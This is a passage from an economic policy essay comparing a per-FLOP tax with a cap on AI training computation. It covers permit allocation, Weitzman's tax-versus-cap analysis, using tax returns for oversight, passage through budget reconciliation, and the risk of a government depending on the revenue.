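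However, the proposed way of allocating permits would weaken the cap. Permits cover electric power, and each company's allocation would equal the FLOP it already uses multiplied by a benchmark for power per FLOP. A company at the benchmark could therefore continue all its work. If every company halved its power per FLOP, the benchmark would halve too, and they could still perform as many operations as before. Companies might also use more computation now to qualify for more permits later, an incentive that the one-year model leaves out. To reduce total computation, the government would have to cut everyone's allocation by a set percentage each year.

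Christoph would instead cap the total computation for high-risk training runs and enforce the cap with random audits and rising penalties. Christoph models this on the EU's carbon market, where governments initially issued too many permits and the price crashed, which shows that a cap achieves little when it is set too high. Governments later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005, partly because of other climate policies.

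A cap on total computation also doesn't limit the size of any one model. If five developers each held permits for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one could buy the permits of the other four and train a single model with 10^27 FLOP. Christoph expects trading to direct computation to its most valuable uses, but those could include the training run that regulators fear most. A government worried about individual models would also need to limit each training run.

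### When a cap works better than a tax

A tax fixes the price of computation and leaves its quantity uncertain. A cap does the reverse. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is less costly when a government doesn't know how much companies value the activity it wants to limit. With straight-line costs and benefits, the advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − h) / (2c²).

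Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the value of computation to developers. The value of one more unit of computation falls as developers use more, and *c* is how quickly it falls. The harm from one more unit may rise, and *h* is how quickly it rises. A tax is better than a cap if *c* is larger than *h*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

For example, a government might want to hold the largest training run to 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it would otherwise reach 10^27. Using Bornstein and Bedi's model, it sets the tax at $1.49 per 10^18 FLOP. If a better AI model turns out to be worth twice as much to the developer as the government thought, the developer will use 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the tax will have achieved almost nothing. A cap would have held the run to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, whatever the AI model was worth.

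If the government is worried about strain on the electricity grid, the tax may still be the better choice. When each operation does roughly the same harm, *h* is close to zero, and a developer willing to pay for that harm should go ahead. But if models become much more dangerous somewhere between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, *h* is very large over that range and the government should use a cap.

The formula assumes that surprises about value are unrelated to surprises about harm. With AI the two are probably correlated, because a model that is unexpectedly valuable is likely to be unexpectedly capable and therefore more dangerous. A tax would let developers expand just when the government most wanted them to stop, which strengthens the case for a cap.

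A cap on computation protects people only if it is below the amount at which a training run becomes dangerous. Nobody knows what that amount is, and it changes as methods improve. A government could cap each training run and tax the computation below the cap. The tax would address harms that grow steadily with computation, and the cap would guard against a sudden increase in danger. A very steep tax schedule would have much the same effect as a cap, but a rich enough company could still pay the tax on a larger run.

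### Records and money for oversight

Even a FLOP tax too low to slow anyone down could help a government that later decided to slow or steer AI. Tax returns would show who runs large computations, which is part of the monitoring the government would need. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the United States to develop tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

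An annual tax return would arrive too late to stop an 87-day training run, so officials would need monthly returns or advance notice. US law also strictly limits what the tax authority can share with other agencies, so Congress would have to let it pass the figures to AI safety officials. A reporting law could collect the same information without a tax, but companies would have less reason to report accurately if no auditor checked their financial records.

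Oversight costs little compared with what the tax could raise. Faivre and Cen report that NIST, which houses the government's centre for testing AI, requested $73 million for its AI work in fiscal 2027. A single training run of 10^27 FLOP would raise $100 million at the ten-cent rate. But the money would go into the general budget unless the law reserved it for oversight. As an example of reserved funding, Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

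### Passing the tax through Congress

A tax might be easier to pass than a safety law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI over regulating it.

The advantage of using reconciliation is limited. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, opponents can remove any provision of a reconciliation bill that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero, but they left the legal requirement to have insurance in place. A FLOP tax and the returns needed to collect it would probably be allowed, but a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities probably wouldn't. Opponents could also challenge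 a tax so steep that it would raise almost nothing, because its main purpose would be to stop the activity being taxed. A later majority could repeal the tax by the same process.

### Whether a government would come to depend on the revenue

A government that relied on a FLOP tax might hesitate to slow the industry that paid it. This is unlikely at low rates, because $100 million from a large training run is trivial in a federal budget of trillions of dollars. It would be more likely if spending on chip time reached trillions of dollars a year, because losing the tax would then cause a serious budget shortfall.

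A higher tax rate could slow AI development and still raise more revenue. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a developer that would otherwise train with 10^27 FLOP pays about $740 million at the $1.49 rate and $1.2 billion at the $6.14 rate, even though the higher rate shrinks the training run to a fifth of that size. A treasury that wanted more revenue would therefore favour a rate that also slowed development, as long as companies didn't move abroad. A ban or a strict cap, however, could eliminate most of the revenue.

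Tobacco shows that such a conflict can influence policy. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies make annual payments to American states. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond while it appealed a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of states then asked the court to reduce the bond. But their dependence on the money didn't stop states from continuing to raise cigarette taxes and restrict smoking in public places.

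A safety agency funded by the tax would have a conflict of interest, since its budget would grow with the training runs it was supposed to restrain. Congress avoided this with the FDA's tobacco fees by fixing the total for each year and dividing it among companies by market share, so the agency doesn't collect more if people smoke more. A fixed annual levy, divided among AI developers by the FLOP they used, would pay for oversight in the same way.
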